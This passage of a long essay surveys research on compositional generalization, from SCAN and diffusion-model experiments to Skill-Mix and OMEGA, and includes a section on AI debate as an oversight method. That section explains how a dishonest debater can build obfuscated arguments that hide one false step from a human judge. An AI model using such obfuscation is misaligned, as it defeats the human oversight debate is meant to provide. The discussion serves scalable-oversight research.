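The additive scorer loses its advantage if interactions tend to be harmful when the parts score high, which could easily happen. A strong cleaning product is often strong because it is chemically reactive, which can make it dangerous to mix with another. Two drugs that each lower blood pressure effectively may lower it too far together. If the interaction averages −0.5 × (u + w), the pair that scores 4.6 is worth only 2.3. If it averages −1.2 × (u + w), the pair is worth −0.9, and a wider search makes the result worse. With a million options per slot, the winning score rises to 6.9 and the winner's value falls to −1.4.

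Longer outputs also have more parts that can interact. A plan with ten parts has 45 pairs. If each part contributes independently with a standard deviation of 1 and each pair interacts with a standard deviation of 0.5, the pairwise interactions account for more than half of the variation in the plan's value, even without counting interactions among three or more parts.

### When some combinations settle the rest

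If there are no interactions at all, a few examples are enough to determine everything. Choose one reference option for each slot, a₀ and b₀. Then

V(a, b) = V(a, b₀) + V(a₀, b) − V(a₀, b₀).

So with 1,000 options per slot, ratings of 1,999 pairs fix the values of all one million.

The shortcut gives large errors when options interact as in the earlier example. A rating of option a paired with b₀ includes the interaction between them, which doesn't help predict how a will combine with anything else. If a scorer uses the formula anyway, its top pair scores about 7.9 but has a true value of about 2.6, because selection favors options that happen to work well with the reference partners. The additive scorer avoided this because we gave it the exact values of u and w, which in practice would require trying each option with many partners.

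Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, prove a much more general version of the positive result. They consider any output of the form

f(z) = C(φ₁(z₁), …, φ_K(z_K)),

where z₁ to z_K describe the parts, each function φ turns a description into a component, and C combines the components. In their main example, each component is a picture of a simple colored shape, and C lays one picture over the other. Unlike addition, C can allow for interactions such as one shape hiding another.

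The theorem states that a model which matches f exactly on the training combinations also matches it on all the others, under these assumptions:

- The model uses the same combining function C as the real process.
- Every value of every part occurs somewhere in training.
- The training combinations vary enough to reveal each component completely. For instance, if one shape always covers the same corner of another, the model can't learn what that corner looks like.
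- The functions are smooth, and there is at least one training example for which the model's components are correct.

Wiedemer and colleagues tested this on images in which at least one of the two shapes stayed close to a standard form. A network with the right combining function built in scored an R² of 0.951 over all combinations, where 1 means perfect reconstruction and 0 means no better than always predicting the average image. An ordinary network scored 0.948 on the kinds of combinations it had seen but −0.50 over all combinations. The built-in function did not help with positions of a shape that the researchers had left out of the training data.

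The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since one model that violated them still generalized well. Outside such experiments, the harder condition to meet is that the combining function must be known. Wiedemer and colleagues note that for language it is unknown and has to be learned. A scorer for research plans would also have to learn it, because nobody can write down the function that turns the merits of the steps into the merit of the plan. The theorem also requires a perfect fit to the training data and doesn't bound the errors when the fit is imperfect.

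Wiedemer's models received the correct description of every part. *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation* (Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues, 2023) examines when a model can work out the parts from whole images. The paper assumes that each image is a sum of separate images, one per object, and that the model has the same additive form. The mapping from descriptions to images must be smooth, reversible and sufficiently nonlinear, and the training examples must form a connected region. Under these conditions, a model that reconstructs the training images perfectly has separated the objects correctly and renders every new combination of familiar objects as the process that generated the training images would.

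In the experiment, two balls moved up and down, but the training images never showed both in the upper half. The additive model could still generate images with both balls high, but a non-additive one could not. The theory does not cover occlusion, because an image in which one ball hides part of the other is not a sum of two images.

Lachapelle and colleagues also add a caveat that matters for Judgment. The new combinations "might not always be reasonable", because the theorem doesn't guarantee that every combination of familiar parts makes sense. For example, if two solid balls can each be anywhere, the combinations include both being in the same place. The model would draw that picture accurately, but someone would still have to notice that the scene is impossible.

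### Factored cognition

Learning the value of wholes from data seems to require either a known rule for combining the values of the parts or a great many examples. Factored cognition is an attempt to avoid this by splitting a hard judgment into many small ones, each familiar enough for a person to make reliably. Some of the small questions are explicitly about how the parts interact, such as whether bleach and ammonia react, in addition to whether each is safe on its own.

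In one version, iterated amplification, developers first train a model to imitate a person doing small tasks. The person then tackles a larger problem by handing pieces of it to copies of the model, and a second model learns to imitate the whole team. Alignment researcher Beth Barnes described this process in an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP (2021). Each repetition produces a model that imitates a larger tree of small tasks. If each task splits into ten, six levels of splitting give a million of the smallest tasks.

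Debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, is meant to avoid going through the whole tree. Two AIs argue about an answer and follow their disagreement down to a single small question. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that has written a large piece of software. A second AI claims that a certain function returns a wrong value, the first defends it by tracing the function's steps, and the argument narrows to which version of a library the company has installed. A human judge can check that without understanding the rest of the program.

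*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the shortcut is needed because an argument a human could follow in full may be far too long for an AI to write out, even when the AI's own calculation is short. But the shortcut works only if the honest debater can find where the other side's argument fails.

### Obfuscated arguments

In 2020 Barnes and Christiano reported that this condition can fail in practice. In their tests of debate, people debated and judged physics questions, and a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with one fatal error that nobody could find. The honest debater knew the conclusion was wrong but could only say there must be a mistake somewhere.

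The dishonest debater can build such an argument from a false claim F and a statement A that, as far as anyone can tell, has a 50% chance of being true. The debater asserts both A and "if A, then F". In formal logic, an "if" statement is false only when its first half is true and its second half is false. Since F is false, "if A, then F" is false when A is true, and true when A is false. So exactly one of the two assertions is false, and which one depends on whether A is true.

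With a little more care, the debater can split each assertion in two again, using new uncertain statements, without adding another error. After ten rounds of splitting, there are 1,024 assertions, and exactly one is false. Each has a 99.9% chance of being true, so a judge who checks one at random will almost certainly find nothing wrong. A scorer that averages the plausibility of the steps would give the argument a score of 99.9%.

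This is a more basic problem for Judgment than an unknown combining function. Everyone knows how the parts combine, since the argument is sound only if every assertion is true, and someone could judge each assertion if given enough time. But finding the false one may take more work than anyone can do. (How reliably trained scorers rate individual steps is a separate, empirical question, and so is how often models slip when carrying out long chains of steps.)

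Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a less artificial example. Let x be the product of two enormous primes. A quick test shows that x isn't prime, but no known practical method can find its factors. A dishonest debater claims that x is prime, divides the numbers between 1 and x into ranges, and asserts for each range that it contains no factor. Both debaters can tell that one of these assertions is false, but neither can tell which.

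A judge might learn to distrust that style of argument. Barnes and Christiano thought the physics arguments were harder to recognize, because honest arguments can also be long and depend on every step being right. An expert may distrust an argument from experience but be unable to explain why to a layperson. However, Barnes and Christiano did not systematically test whether other experts could find the flaws, and it is unclear how often the method works outside physics.

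### Prover-estimator debate

One fix is to make the debaters write out the whole argument in a form that people can judge. This prevents them from hiding a flaw in unexplored branches but loses the efficiency of examining only one path. Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a different rule that doesn't require anyone to find the flaw. A prover splits the claim into subclaims, and an estimator states a probability for each. The prover then picks a subclaim, says whether its probability is too high or too low, and splits that subclaim. In each round, the prover gains points by correctly predicting the direction in which the estimator's probabilities are inconsistent with those from the previous round. In the last round, a human judgment replaces the estimator's probabilities.

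Under this rule, the prover gains almost nothing from obfuscation, because it can't point to a probability that is badly wrong. Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither side can tell which. The estimator gives each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever one the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 0.1. If the prover hides the error again in the next round, the estimate is off by about 0.01.

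Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for every prover, there is an estimator that keeps a dishonest prover's average gains low with limited extra computation. The bound on the estimator's size includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per split. This factor is 64 for two subclaims but about a billion for ten, so each claim must be split into only a few subclaims. The proof shows only that a suitable estimator exists. Its procedure for constructing one requires the correct answers, so in practice training would have to find the estimator another way.

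An honest prover can win if it can answer every subclaim correctly and its argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε. For example, if two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, a quarter of the favorable ones must be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ = 4. An argument with ten essential steps has ρ = 10, because an error in any step overturns the conclusion and the errors could fall on different steps in different cases.

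This number largely determines how practical the method is. In an ordinary recursive debate that picks subclaims at random, the number of debates needed to catch one flaw grows as q^d, where d is the number of rounds. In prover-estimator debate, the number needed for a useful training signal grows as ρ^d. With ten subclaims (q = 10) and six rounds, random checking needs about a million debates. Prover-estimator debate also needs about a million if ρ = 10, but only about 4,000 if ρ = 4, ignoring constant factors.

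An early version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, which the researchers corrected by changing the definition of stability. The corrected guarantee still holds only on average, and it assumes that the final human judgments are right. More importantly, the protocol protects the judge from obfuscated arguments without distinguishing them from honest ones, so it also rejects correct arguments if the prover can't find a stable way to make them.

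Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using machine-checkable proofs for mathematical subclaims, which tend to depend on every step, and prover-estimator debate for conclusions that rest on many pieces of imperfect evidence. Claims about safety often fit neither method. For example, a mixture of 20 chemicals is safe only if none of its 190 pairs, and no larger group, reacts dangerously. One dangerous reaction makes the safety claim false, just as one wrong step breaks a proof, but a proof checker can't be used to determine whether two chemicals will react.

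## Experiments on small networks trained from scratch

The dispute over Assembly is older than language models. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn observed that anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John". They explained this by supposing that the mind applies rules to symbols, so a rule that handles one sentence also handles the other. A neural network learns associations from examples, and although training might teach it both sentences, nothing in its design guarantees this.

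The challenge is hard to test on a large language model because nobody knows everything in its training data. If the model combines two ideas correctly, somebody may already have written the combination down, as in Demski's story about the chemist. Researchers therefore also train small networks from scratch on artificial data. Because they generate every example, they know exactly which combinations are missing. They can also train the same network many times, changing one thing each time.

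### SCAN and the "jump" test

In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2017) turned the challenge into a test called SCAN. It has 20,910 commands built from 13 words, and the network has to translate each into a sequence of actions. For example, "jump left" means turning left and then jumping. They tried 180 designs of recurrent network, which reads a command one word at a time and was then standard in machine translation.

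When Lake and Baroni trained networks on a random 80% of the commands, the best design got 99.8% of the rest right. One design scored about 93% after training on just 4% of the commands, but only about 5% after training on 1%.

They then trained the networks on "jump" only as a command by itself, and on the other verbs both alone and in longer commands. They tested the networks on commands like "jump twice". A person who knows "run", "run twice" and "jump" would have no trouble with this, but the best network got 1.2% right. The same experiment with "turn left" gave 90.3%, because turning left is part of many other actions, such as walking left, so the networks had seen it in many contexts.

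"Jump" appeared in about a tenth of the 100,000 training examples, but the network didn't learn to combine it with other words after roughly 10,000 exposures. Lake and Baroni then added different longer commands containing "jump" to the training data. Accuracy on the remaining ones rose to 38.3% with eight added commands, 77.8% with 16 and 88.4% with 32. A part can therefore be very common in the training data and still not be familiar in the way recombination requires.

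The networks also had trouble with longer action sequences. After training on commands that needed up to 22 actions, the best design got only 20.8% right on commands that needed more. Giving it the correct answer length raised this to 60.2%. Even the successes didn't look much like rule-following. One network that had learned "turn left" almost perfectly could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left".

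The "jump" result is debatable as evidence about composition. Lake and Baroni acknowledged that the network could not have learned from the data that jumping is the same sort of action as walking. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018), a direct reply, argued that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalization. A network's design also affects its results. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) reported substantially better results from a network that processes grammar and meaning separately. Convolutional networks, which process several neighboring words at once, also did better than recurrent ones, but according to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) their errors were unsystematic, which suggests that they had not fully learned any of the rules.

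*Measuring Compositional Generalization* (2020) introduced CFQ, a more realistic benchmark than earlier ones, in which a network must translate questions about films and people into database queries. It divided the questions so that individual words and rules were about equally frequent in training and testing, but their combinations were as different as possible. Networks that scored above 95% on a random split averaged below 20% on these splits. *-CFQ* (2020) extended the data and found that composition remained difficult at every training size, although more data kept helping. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026) points out that this way of splitting the data measures differences among inputs or among outputs, but ignores the mapping between them that the network is supposed to learn.

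### Training a network to compose

One remedy Lake and Baroni suggested in their first paper was to train a network on many small languages instead of one. They reported the result in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (*Nature*, 2023). The network was a transformer, the type used in language models. In each training episode, it received a few instructions in an invented language with their correct answers, and then had to carry out new instructions in the same language. The meanings of the words changed from one episode to the next, so instead of memorizing them, the network had to work out each word's meaning from the examples and combine the words correctly.

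Lake and Baroni gave 25 people a similar task, in which nonsense words stood for colored circles or for operations such as repeating something three times. People's answers matched the rules of the language about 81% of the time, and the network's matched them about as often. The network also made some of the same types of mistakes, but this is less impressive because the researchers had included such mistakes in its training.

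Critics objected that Lake and Baroni had trained the network specifically for composition. Fodor and Pylyshyn had asked for a design that guarantees systematic behavior, whereas this network had an ordinary design and acquired the behavior through special training. The objection matters less for Assembly, since the origin of the skill makes no difference to a user. It does matter whether the skill extends to types of composition that the network has not practiced. Networks trained this way made errors on fewer than 1% of SCAN's "jump" commands, but they got every one of the longer action sequences wrong and also failed on sentence structures more complex than those in training.

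### Skills that multiply

Image generators allow a similar test with pictures. A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes it step by step until an image remains, guided by a description of what to draw. *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (Okawa, Lubana and colleagues, 2023) trained small diffusion models on pictures of circles and triangles that were red or blue and large or small. The training data contained four of the eight possible combinations. The missing combination least like the training data, a small blue triangle, differed from every training combination in at least two properties.

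The model learned rough shapes and sizes by the fourth pass through the data, but drew almost everything in red, the most common color, until about the tenth. Around the twentieth pass, it could draw combinations missing from the training data if they differed from a training combination in only one property. It suddenly began drawing small blue triangles around the fortieth. Color had held the model back, because a picture is right only if its shape, size and color are all right.

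Okawa and colleagues describe this with a simple formula. If a model has probability p of learning a skill in each time step, and a task needs n independent skills, the probability that it has learned them all after t steps is

P = (1 − (1 − p)ᵗ)ⁿ.

If a model has a 90% chance of having learned each of 20 skills, its chance of having learned all 20 is only 12%. Doubling the training time raises the chance for each skill to 99%, and for all 20 to 82%. The combined ability seems to leap suddenly, although each skill improved gradually. The formula also gives reason for optimism about long combinations, since reaching a 95% chance of having all 20 skills takes only about twice as long as reaching a 95% chance of having one.

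However, the formula assumes that a model with all the skills can automatically combine them, which is what Assembly claims. The suddenness also depends partly on how outputs are scored. Okawa and colleagues multiplied the estimated probabilities that shape, size and color were right, and when they added them instead, progress looked smooth. Multiplying is better if a partly correct output is useless, like a proof with one wrong step.

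### Hidden capabilities

A network may be able to produce a combination before it can do so when prompted. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained diffusion models on large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, then prompted them for small blue ones. Early in training, the models instead drew something close to one of the training combinations. In some runs they learned to draw small blue circles after about 8,000 training steps, but in others they still hadn't by the end of training.

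Park and colleagues then tried specifying a stronger blue than the training descriptions used and, separately, adding the component for "blue" directly to the model's internal representation. With either method, every run produced small blue circles from about 6,000 steps on. Neither method worked before then.

Park and colleagues found something similar in photographs of celebrities, using a training set without any women in hats. After 2 million training steps, the model still failed to produce a woman in a hat when asked in the ordinary way, but it produced one when they changed its internal representation. Incomplete descriptions made the problem worse. When they deleted the word "red" from more and more of the training descriptions of red triangles, the model's "blue triangles" turned purple and finally red, because it had learned to treat red as part of being a triangle.

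A failed request is therefore weak evidence that a network can't make a combination. This complicates the case against Assembly. It also complicates safety testing, because a tester could wrongly conclude that a model lacks a dangerous ability. But the researchers could amplify "blue" because they knew the picture was supposed to be blue, and nobody could do the same for an idea that no one has had.

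### Number of combinations and number of images

*Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (Sethi, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether, with a fixed number of training images, it is better to show a model a few combinations many times or many combinations a few times. The researchers trained diffusion models on 8, 16 or 24 of the 32 possible combinations of four shapes and eight colors, using 5,000, 10,000 or 15,000 images in total. The training images always included every shape and every color. A program then checked the shape and color of each generated picture.

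The models drew the missing combinations better when the images covered more combinations, even though each combination then had fewer images. Adding more images of the same combinations did not consistently help. With 10,000 images spread over 24 combinations, the models drew all eight missing combinations correctly every time.

In another experiment, Sethi and colleagues varied the numbers of shapes and colors, with about 15,000 images in each case. When each shape appeared in training with two colors on average, accuracy on combinations missing from training was around 40%. With four colors it was between 59% and 100%, and with six or more it was always 100%. This resembles the "jump" result, where accuracy depended on how many different commands contained the word. Twelve settings were too few to separate the effect of the number of colors per shape from that of the total number of combinations.

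An experiment with robots shows why the number of training combinations each word appears in may matter more than the fraction of all combinations covered. *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025) trained a robot on a third of the possible instructions, each made of a verb, an adjective and a noun. Its success rate on the other instructions was 85.1% with 6 verbs, 6 adjectives and 5 nouns (180 instructions), but 29% with 4 verbs, 4 adjectives and 3 nouns (48 instructions). Training included about ten instructions per verb with the larger vocabulary and four with the smaller one.

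Some pairs of skills remained difficult to combine in the image experiments. When Sethi and colleagues combined size with shape and trained on about 75% of the combinations, the models got the size right in only 72.3% of the rest. This is likely because a circle, a square and a triangle with the same 10-pixel radius have quite different areas, so what a model learns about size from circles doesn't carry over directly to triangles. The models did even worse at combining shape with number, and in most of those pictures, neighboring objects touched and merged into one.

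### Outside the trained range

A new combination of familiar values is different from a new value. Sethi and colleagues also trained models on single properties and then asked for values outside the training range:

- **Size:** After training on circles with radii from 5 to 20 pixels, the models succeeded up to 24 pixels but failed from 27.
- **Position:** Accuracy was 49% at 4.6 pixels outside the training area and 11% at 5.8 pixels.
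- **Number:** After training on pictures of two to seven circles, accuracy for zero, one, eight and nine circles averaged 52.5%, with large differences between runs.
- **Rotation:** Four of ten identical models, which differed only in their random starting point, handled every angle outside the range. Three failed badly at the angles furthest from it, where one drew X-shaped blobs instead of arrows.

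All the models were perfect on the training values, so performance on those values did not predict which would fail outside the training range. Increasing the number of images from 10,000 to 80,000 made no clear difference outside that range. A model about 14 times larger averaged better results on position and number, but not on size or rotation.

An unfamiliar value could also spoil the familiar parts of a picture. In a model trained on size, position, shape and color together, asking for a position outside the training range lowered shape accuracy from 100% to 32%, although the shapes were familiar. Color accuracy stayed at 100%. An unfamiliar size had no effect on the other three properties. A failure in one part can therefore spread to some parts and not others, and it would be hard to predict which without running the experiment.

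### Scale and coverage

Most of these networks are tiny by current standards, so size might solve the problem. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) found in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* that a standard network could generalize across tasks with a shared compositional structure if they increased the data and the model size. The result held for different ways of describing the tasks to the network, but it requires training data that sufficiently covers the space of tasks. The first version, from July 2025, had the stronger title *Scale leads to compositional generalization*.

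*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) separated the effects of the amount of data and its variety, and attributed the improvement to variety. When training covered more combinations, the vision models learned to represent each object as a sum of components, one for each property, such as color or shape. This makes new combinations easy to handle, as it did for the additive model of Lachapelle and colleagues.

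Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (earlier titled *The Coverage Principle*), tried to state exactly which combinations a network can learn from given data. Their main task uses two lookup tables filled in at random. The first turns two input symbols into an intermediate symbol, and the second turns the intermediate symbol and a third input symbol into the answer. The training data include only the three input symbols and the answer.

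Suppose the pairs AB and CD lead to the same intermediate symbol. The network isn't given this information, but it may learn from its training examples that ABE and CDE have the same answer, as do ABF and CDF. If it has also been trained on the answer to ABG, it can then infer the answer to CDG. Chang and colleagues define the coverage of a dataset as all the inputs that such substitutions can connect to a training example. On test inputs outside the coverage, accuracy stayed at 2%, the chance of correctly guessing one of 50 symbols, no matter how long they trained the network.

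The network could still fail on inputs inside the coverage. It learned an input much faster when more training examples supported the substitution. With 50 symbols, about 61,000 combinations had individual steps that could appear in training, and the network had to train on around 20,000 of them before it got the rest right. The amount of data needed grew roughly as the number of symbols to the power 2.26, so doubling the number of symbols required nearly five times as much data, while the number of possible inputs grew eightfold. The exponent stayed the same when Chang and colleagues increased the model from 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters.

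Training the model to write down the intermediate symbol reduced the data needed, just as writing out the intermediate answer helped in the experiment by Abreu and colleagues. But writing down this symbol didn't fully solve a harder version of the task, in which one symbol affects the answer both directly and through the intermediate symbol. Many real problems have this structure. For example, a drug's dose affects both how well it works and how toxic it is. Without written steps, the model failed on the harder version even with 50,000 of the 61,000 combinations. Very long training raised accuracy to 96%, but the model had learned separate versions of each intermediate symbol instead of one.

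The two groups may differ on whether a larger model helps because their tasks are different. Chang and colleagues filled in their tables at random so that the network could rely only on substitution. Most real tasks have more regularity. If a network learns that the order of two numbers doesn't matter in addition, it can apply this to numbers it has never seen together, and if two steps use the same operation, practice on one helps with the other. Chang and colleagues list both as ways to get beyond coverage. A larger model may be better at finding such regularities, but in these experiments even a large one needed training data with enough different combinations of the parts.

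### What toy tasks leave out

In all of these experiments, the researchers chose the parts in advance and told the network which ones to combine. A SCAN command specifies the verb and the number of repetitions, and the image models receive a label for each property, such as "green" and "triangle". The experiments therefore test whether networks can produce a combination they are given, but not whether they can find combinations worth making.

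The importance of having many partners raises a further problem for research. A technique that scientists have used in dozens of fields might be easy for a model to apply in another. A concept from last year's papers may have appeared in only one or two contexts, which would put it closer to "jump". Nobody has shown that the thresholds from shapes and colors apply to scientific concepts, and it isn't clear how to count a concept's partners, since that again depends on the grain. (Experiments on pretrained language models use more realistic parts, but give up certainty about what was in the training data.)

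The researchers also knew the correct output for every toy task in advance, so none of these experiments could have produced a superhuman result in the strongest sense. Every combination of shape and color makes a valid picture, and a short program can check it, but neither is true of research ideas.

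## Experiments on large language models

Large language models are trained on trillions of words that developers rarely publish, so researchers can't simply look up whether a combination is new to a model. Instead, they can estimate how many combinations the data could contain, invent skills that can't be in the data, or set problems longer than people normally write out.

### Counting combinations with Skill-Mix

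*Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) uses the counting approach. It lists 101 language skills that any model should have read about, such as metaphor and red herring, and 100 fairly rare topics, such as sewing and dueling. A program picks k skills and one topic at random, and the model must illustrate all k skills in at most k − 1 sentences on that topic.

One task asked for a passage about dueling that contained a metaphor, a self-serving bias, a statistical syllogism and some everyday physics. In GPT-4's answer, a duelist calls his victory as certain as an object's fall to the ground. He says that he is nimble, like most duelists of his reputation, and that he could lose only if the battlefield were uneven.

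GPT-4 also graded the answers, and the researchers spot-checked its grades. On its best of three attempts, GPT-4 earned full marks on 94% of tasks with two skills, 52% with four and 29% with six. GPT-3.5 did so on 20% of tasks with three skills and 4% with five. In a stricter version, Yu and colleagues removed the 17 most common skills and gave no credit for a skill if the answer named it. GPT-4 then earned full marks on 12% of tasks with five skills and 8% with six.

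These low scores are still informative because the number of possible tasks is so large. The 84 remaining skills and 100 topics allow about 3.1 billion tasks with five skills. Yu and colleagues estimated that a skill appears in at most 1.44% of passages on average and a topic in at most 0.22%, and that the training data contain at most 50 billion passages. If skills and topics occur independently, the expected number of passages with a given set of five skills and a given topic is at most

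0.0144⁵ × 0.0022 × 50 billion ≈ 0.07.

The data therefore cover at most about 7% of the possible tasks, and GPT-4 solved 12%. Even if it solved every covered task, about five in twelve of its correct answers used a new combination of skills. With six skills, the data cover at most 0.1% of the tasks and GPT-4 solved 8%, so nearly all of its correct answers used new combinations.

The estimates come from RedPajama, a public dataset, because OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4's training data. If that data were ten times as large, the limit for five skills would rise to about 70%, too high to support the argument, but the limit for six skills would rise only to 1%, so that result would still hold. The calculation also assumes that skills occur independently, which Yu and colleagues checked only for pairs.

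Skill-Mix is good evidence for a modest form of Assembly. The prompt named and defined every part, so the model didn't have to find a promising combination. A new passage about dueling also isn't necessarily a good one. Grading was difficult too. When five language researchers graded a sample, their grades differed from each other more than their average differed from GPT-4's grade. LLaMA-2, another grader, favored smaller models from its own family.

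### Practice at combining skills

Small models did badly on Skill-Mix but improved quickly with training. Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024), in *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, trained two of them on about 14,000 short texts written by GPT-4, each illustrating one, two or three skills. The texts with more than one skill used only literary and rhetorical skills, while others, such as logic and everyday physics, appeared only one at a time.

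The models nevertheless got better at combining those other skills. When combining three of them, LLaMA-2-13B earned full marks 37% of the time, up from 4%, and Mistral-7B 49% of the time, up from 8%. LLaMA-2 also improved slightly on combinations larger than any in its training, from 1% to 9% with four skills and from 0% to 2% with five. The models still showed gains when Claude 3 Opus graded the answers instead of GPT-4.

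Training on single skills did much less to help LLaMA-2 combine them. It raised the model's score on one-skill tasks from 46% to 87%, but its score on three-skill tasks only from 4% to 5%.

Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Compositional Generalization of LLMs via Skill Taxonomy Guided Data Synthesis*, argue that single skills are plentiful in ordinary training data but most complex combinations of them are rare. Their program, STEPS, arranges skills into a hierarchy, grouping those that often occur together. It then generates training examples whose skills come from different groups but still make sense together.

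Training on 4,000 STEPS examples raised an instruction-following version of Llama-3-8B from 34.2 to 36.3 on WildBench, a test of complex instructions. Training on 4,000 examples with random combinations instead lowered its score from 34.2 to 30.8. For instruction-following versions of Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, STEPS made almost no difference, but random combinations lowered both scores. Practice at combining therefore seems to help only if the combinations are sensible, and choosing sensible ones is part of the difficulty of recombining ideas.

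### Multiplication and logic puzzles

Arithmetic avoids the grading problem because every answer is either right or wrong. It also provides endless new combinations, since a long multiplication consists of many small ones. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 could multiply single digits but got only 59% of multiplications of two three-digit numbers right. Its accuracy fell towards zero as the numbers got longer. Its accuracy also fell towards zero in logic puzzles that ask which house has which owner and pet, as the number of houses and attributes grew.

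Dziri and colleagues then trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications, up to sizes such as three digits by three digits. It became almost perfect at new problems of those sizes but failed on larger ones. Training it to write out every step didn't fix this, and neither did continuing the training for 60 passes through the data, which cost $50,000.

The wrong answers were often partly right. For example, 347 × 268 must end in 6 because 7 × 8 = 56, so a model can get the last digit without doing the rest of the calculation. The first digits of the two numbers give a rough idea of the size of the answer. Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models matched fragments of calculations they had seen in training instead of learning the general procedure. This resembles the substitution that Chang and colleagues later studied in small networks.

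These results are now mostly of historical interest. In 2024, Yuntian Deng, Yejin Choi and Stuart Shieber got GPT-2 Small, a model over a thousand times smaller than GPT-3, to multiply nine-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy. They trained it with written steps, then gradually removed them. This shows that the difficulty in 2023 wasn't a fixed limit of such networks, though it doesn't show that the model could handle numbers longer than those it had practiced on. Current systems can also write a short program that does the multiplication.

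### Three kinds of generalization in mathematics

Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, used Boden's three kinds of creativity to design a mathematics test. Programs generate the problems from 40 templates and compute the answers, so the researchers could control which techniques a model practiced. They then tested three kinds of generalization:

- **Exploratory:** The model applies a practiced technique to a harder case, such as counting rectangles in a twelve-sided figure after practicing on an eight-sided one.
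- **Compositional:** The model has to merge two techniques that it practiced separately. After finding common factors of whole numbers and, separately, roots of polynomials, it might have to find the greatest common divisor of x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4. These factor into (x³ − 1)(x² + 1) and (x² − 4)(x² + 1), so the answer is x² + 1.
- **Transformative:** The practiced technique becomes hopelessly slow, and the model has to switch to a different one. Suppose it has practiced counting five-letter words case by case, and must now count the words of length n that use three letters at most n − 1 times each. The quick way is to count all 3ⁿ words and subtract the three that repeat a single letter.

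Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, by reinforcement learning on 1,000 problems at a time. Exploratory generalization, the ability to solve harder versions of familiar problems, improved most. In one type of logic puzzle, where the model started at 30%, accuracy rose by 61 percentage points on problems like those in training and by 53 on harder ones. In geometry, the gains were 31 and 8 points.

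For compositional problems, accuracy on the separate techniques often exceeded 69% after training, but accuracy on problems that combined them usually rose by 6 points or less. Accuracy did not improve on problems that combined common factors with polynomial roots. The two pairs of techniques with the largest gains improved by 7.5 and 15 points. When the researchers replaced one technique in those pairs with a related one, most of the gain disappeared.

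Accuracy on transformative problems mostly stayed near zero. On one type, involving the rank of a matrix, accuracy started at 70% and fell 30 points during training. Reinforcement learning had made the model more likely to use the method it had practiced and, apparently, less likely to use the one that worked. These problems are not transformational in Boden's strong sense, though, since counting everything and subtracting the exceptions is a standard technique. The model lacked the ability to choose a different familiar technique.

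Sun and colleagues also tested four leading models of early 2025, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini, without further training. Accuracy fell from near 100% on the simplest problems to near zero on the most complex. On one counting problem, dozens of attempts at the highest level produced no correct answers, although a program could solve an example by tracking just 36 intermediate states. Later models have solved open problems in mathematics, so these scores are weak evidence of what the best systems can do now. The training results are more likely to remain relevant, because they depend on what the model practiced.

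### Skills introduced in the prompt

Someone who wants a model to use an idea from last week has to explain it in the prompt, because the model can't have learned it in training. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can combine skills introduced in the prompt. In one task, an asterisk before two words means replacing each with its opposite, so "Dry Lie" becomes "Wet Stand". A number sign after two words means swapping them. With both signs, "Rich Humble" should become "Proud Poor".

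The prompt contained examples of each operation and usually a few of both together. Extra examples of the combination helped, but extra examples of the single operations made most of the 12 models worse at combining them. Llama-13B's accuracy fell by 7.5% on average when the number of examples of each operation rose from 2 to 30.

Liu and colleagues found that the models often copied whichever type of example was most common. If most examples had only an asterisk, a model would replace the words with their opposites without swapping them. Showing the intermediate result didn't reliably help. But accuracy improved when the researchers rewrote the single-operation examples as incomplete versions of the combined task, with a marker for the missing step to show where each example fitted.

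All 12 were open models, and the newest were Llama 3.3 and two models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. One of these two seemed less affected, but mainly because it had already reached its maximum accuracy on the easier tasks. The leading models of 2026 may well do better on such short puzzles. Still, *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) describes current models as unreliable at solving new problems by combining familiar ones, though it grants that they can perform superhuman tasks.

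### Rewarding the combination

The strongest positive evidence comes from experiments that reward a model for getting a whole combination right. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses functions that transform strings of letters. For example, if f reverses a string and g doubles each letter, a model that can compose them answers g(f("abc")) with "ccbbaa".

Researchers first taught a model individual functions by ordinary next-token training. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on compositions of two functions, rewarding correct outputs. The model learned to compute two-function compositions that were absent from its training. It also got better at compositions of more than two functions, which it had never practiced.

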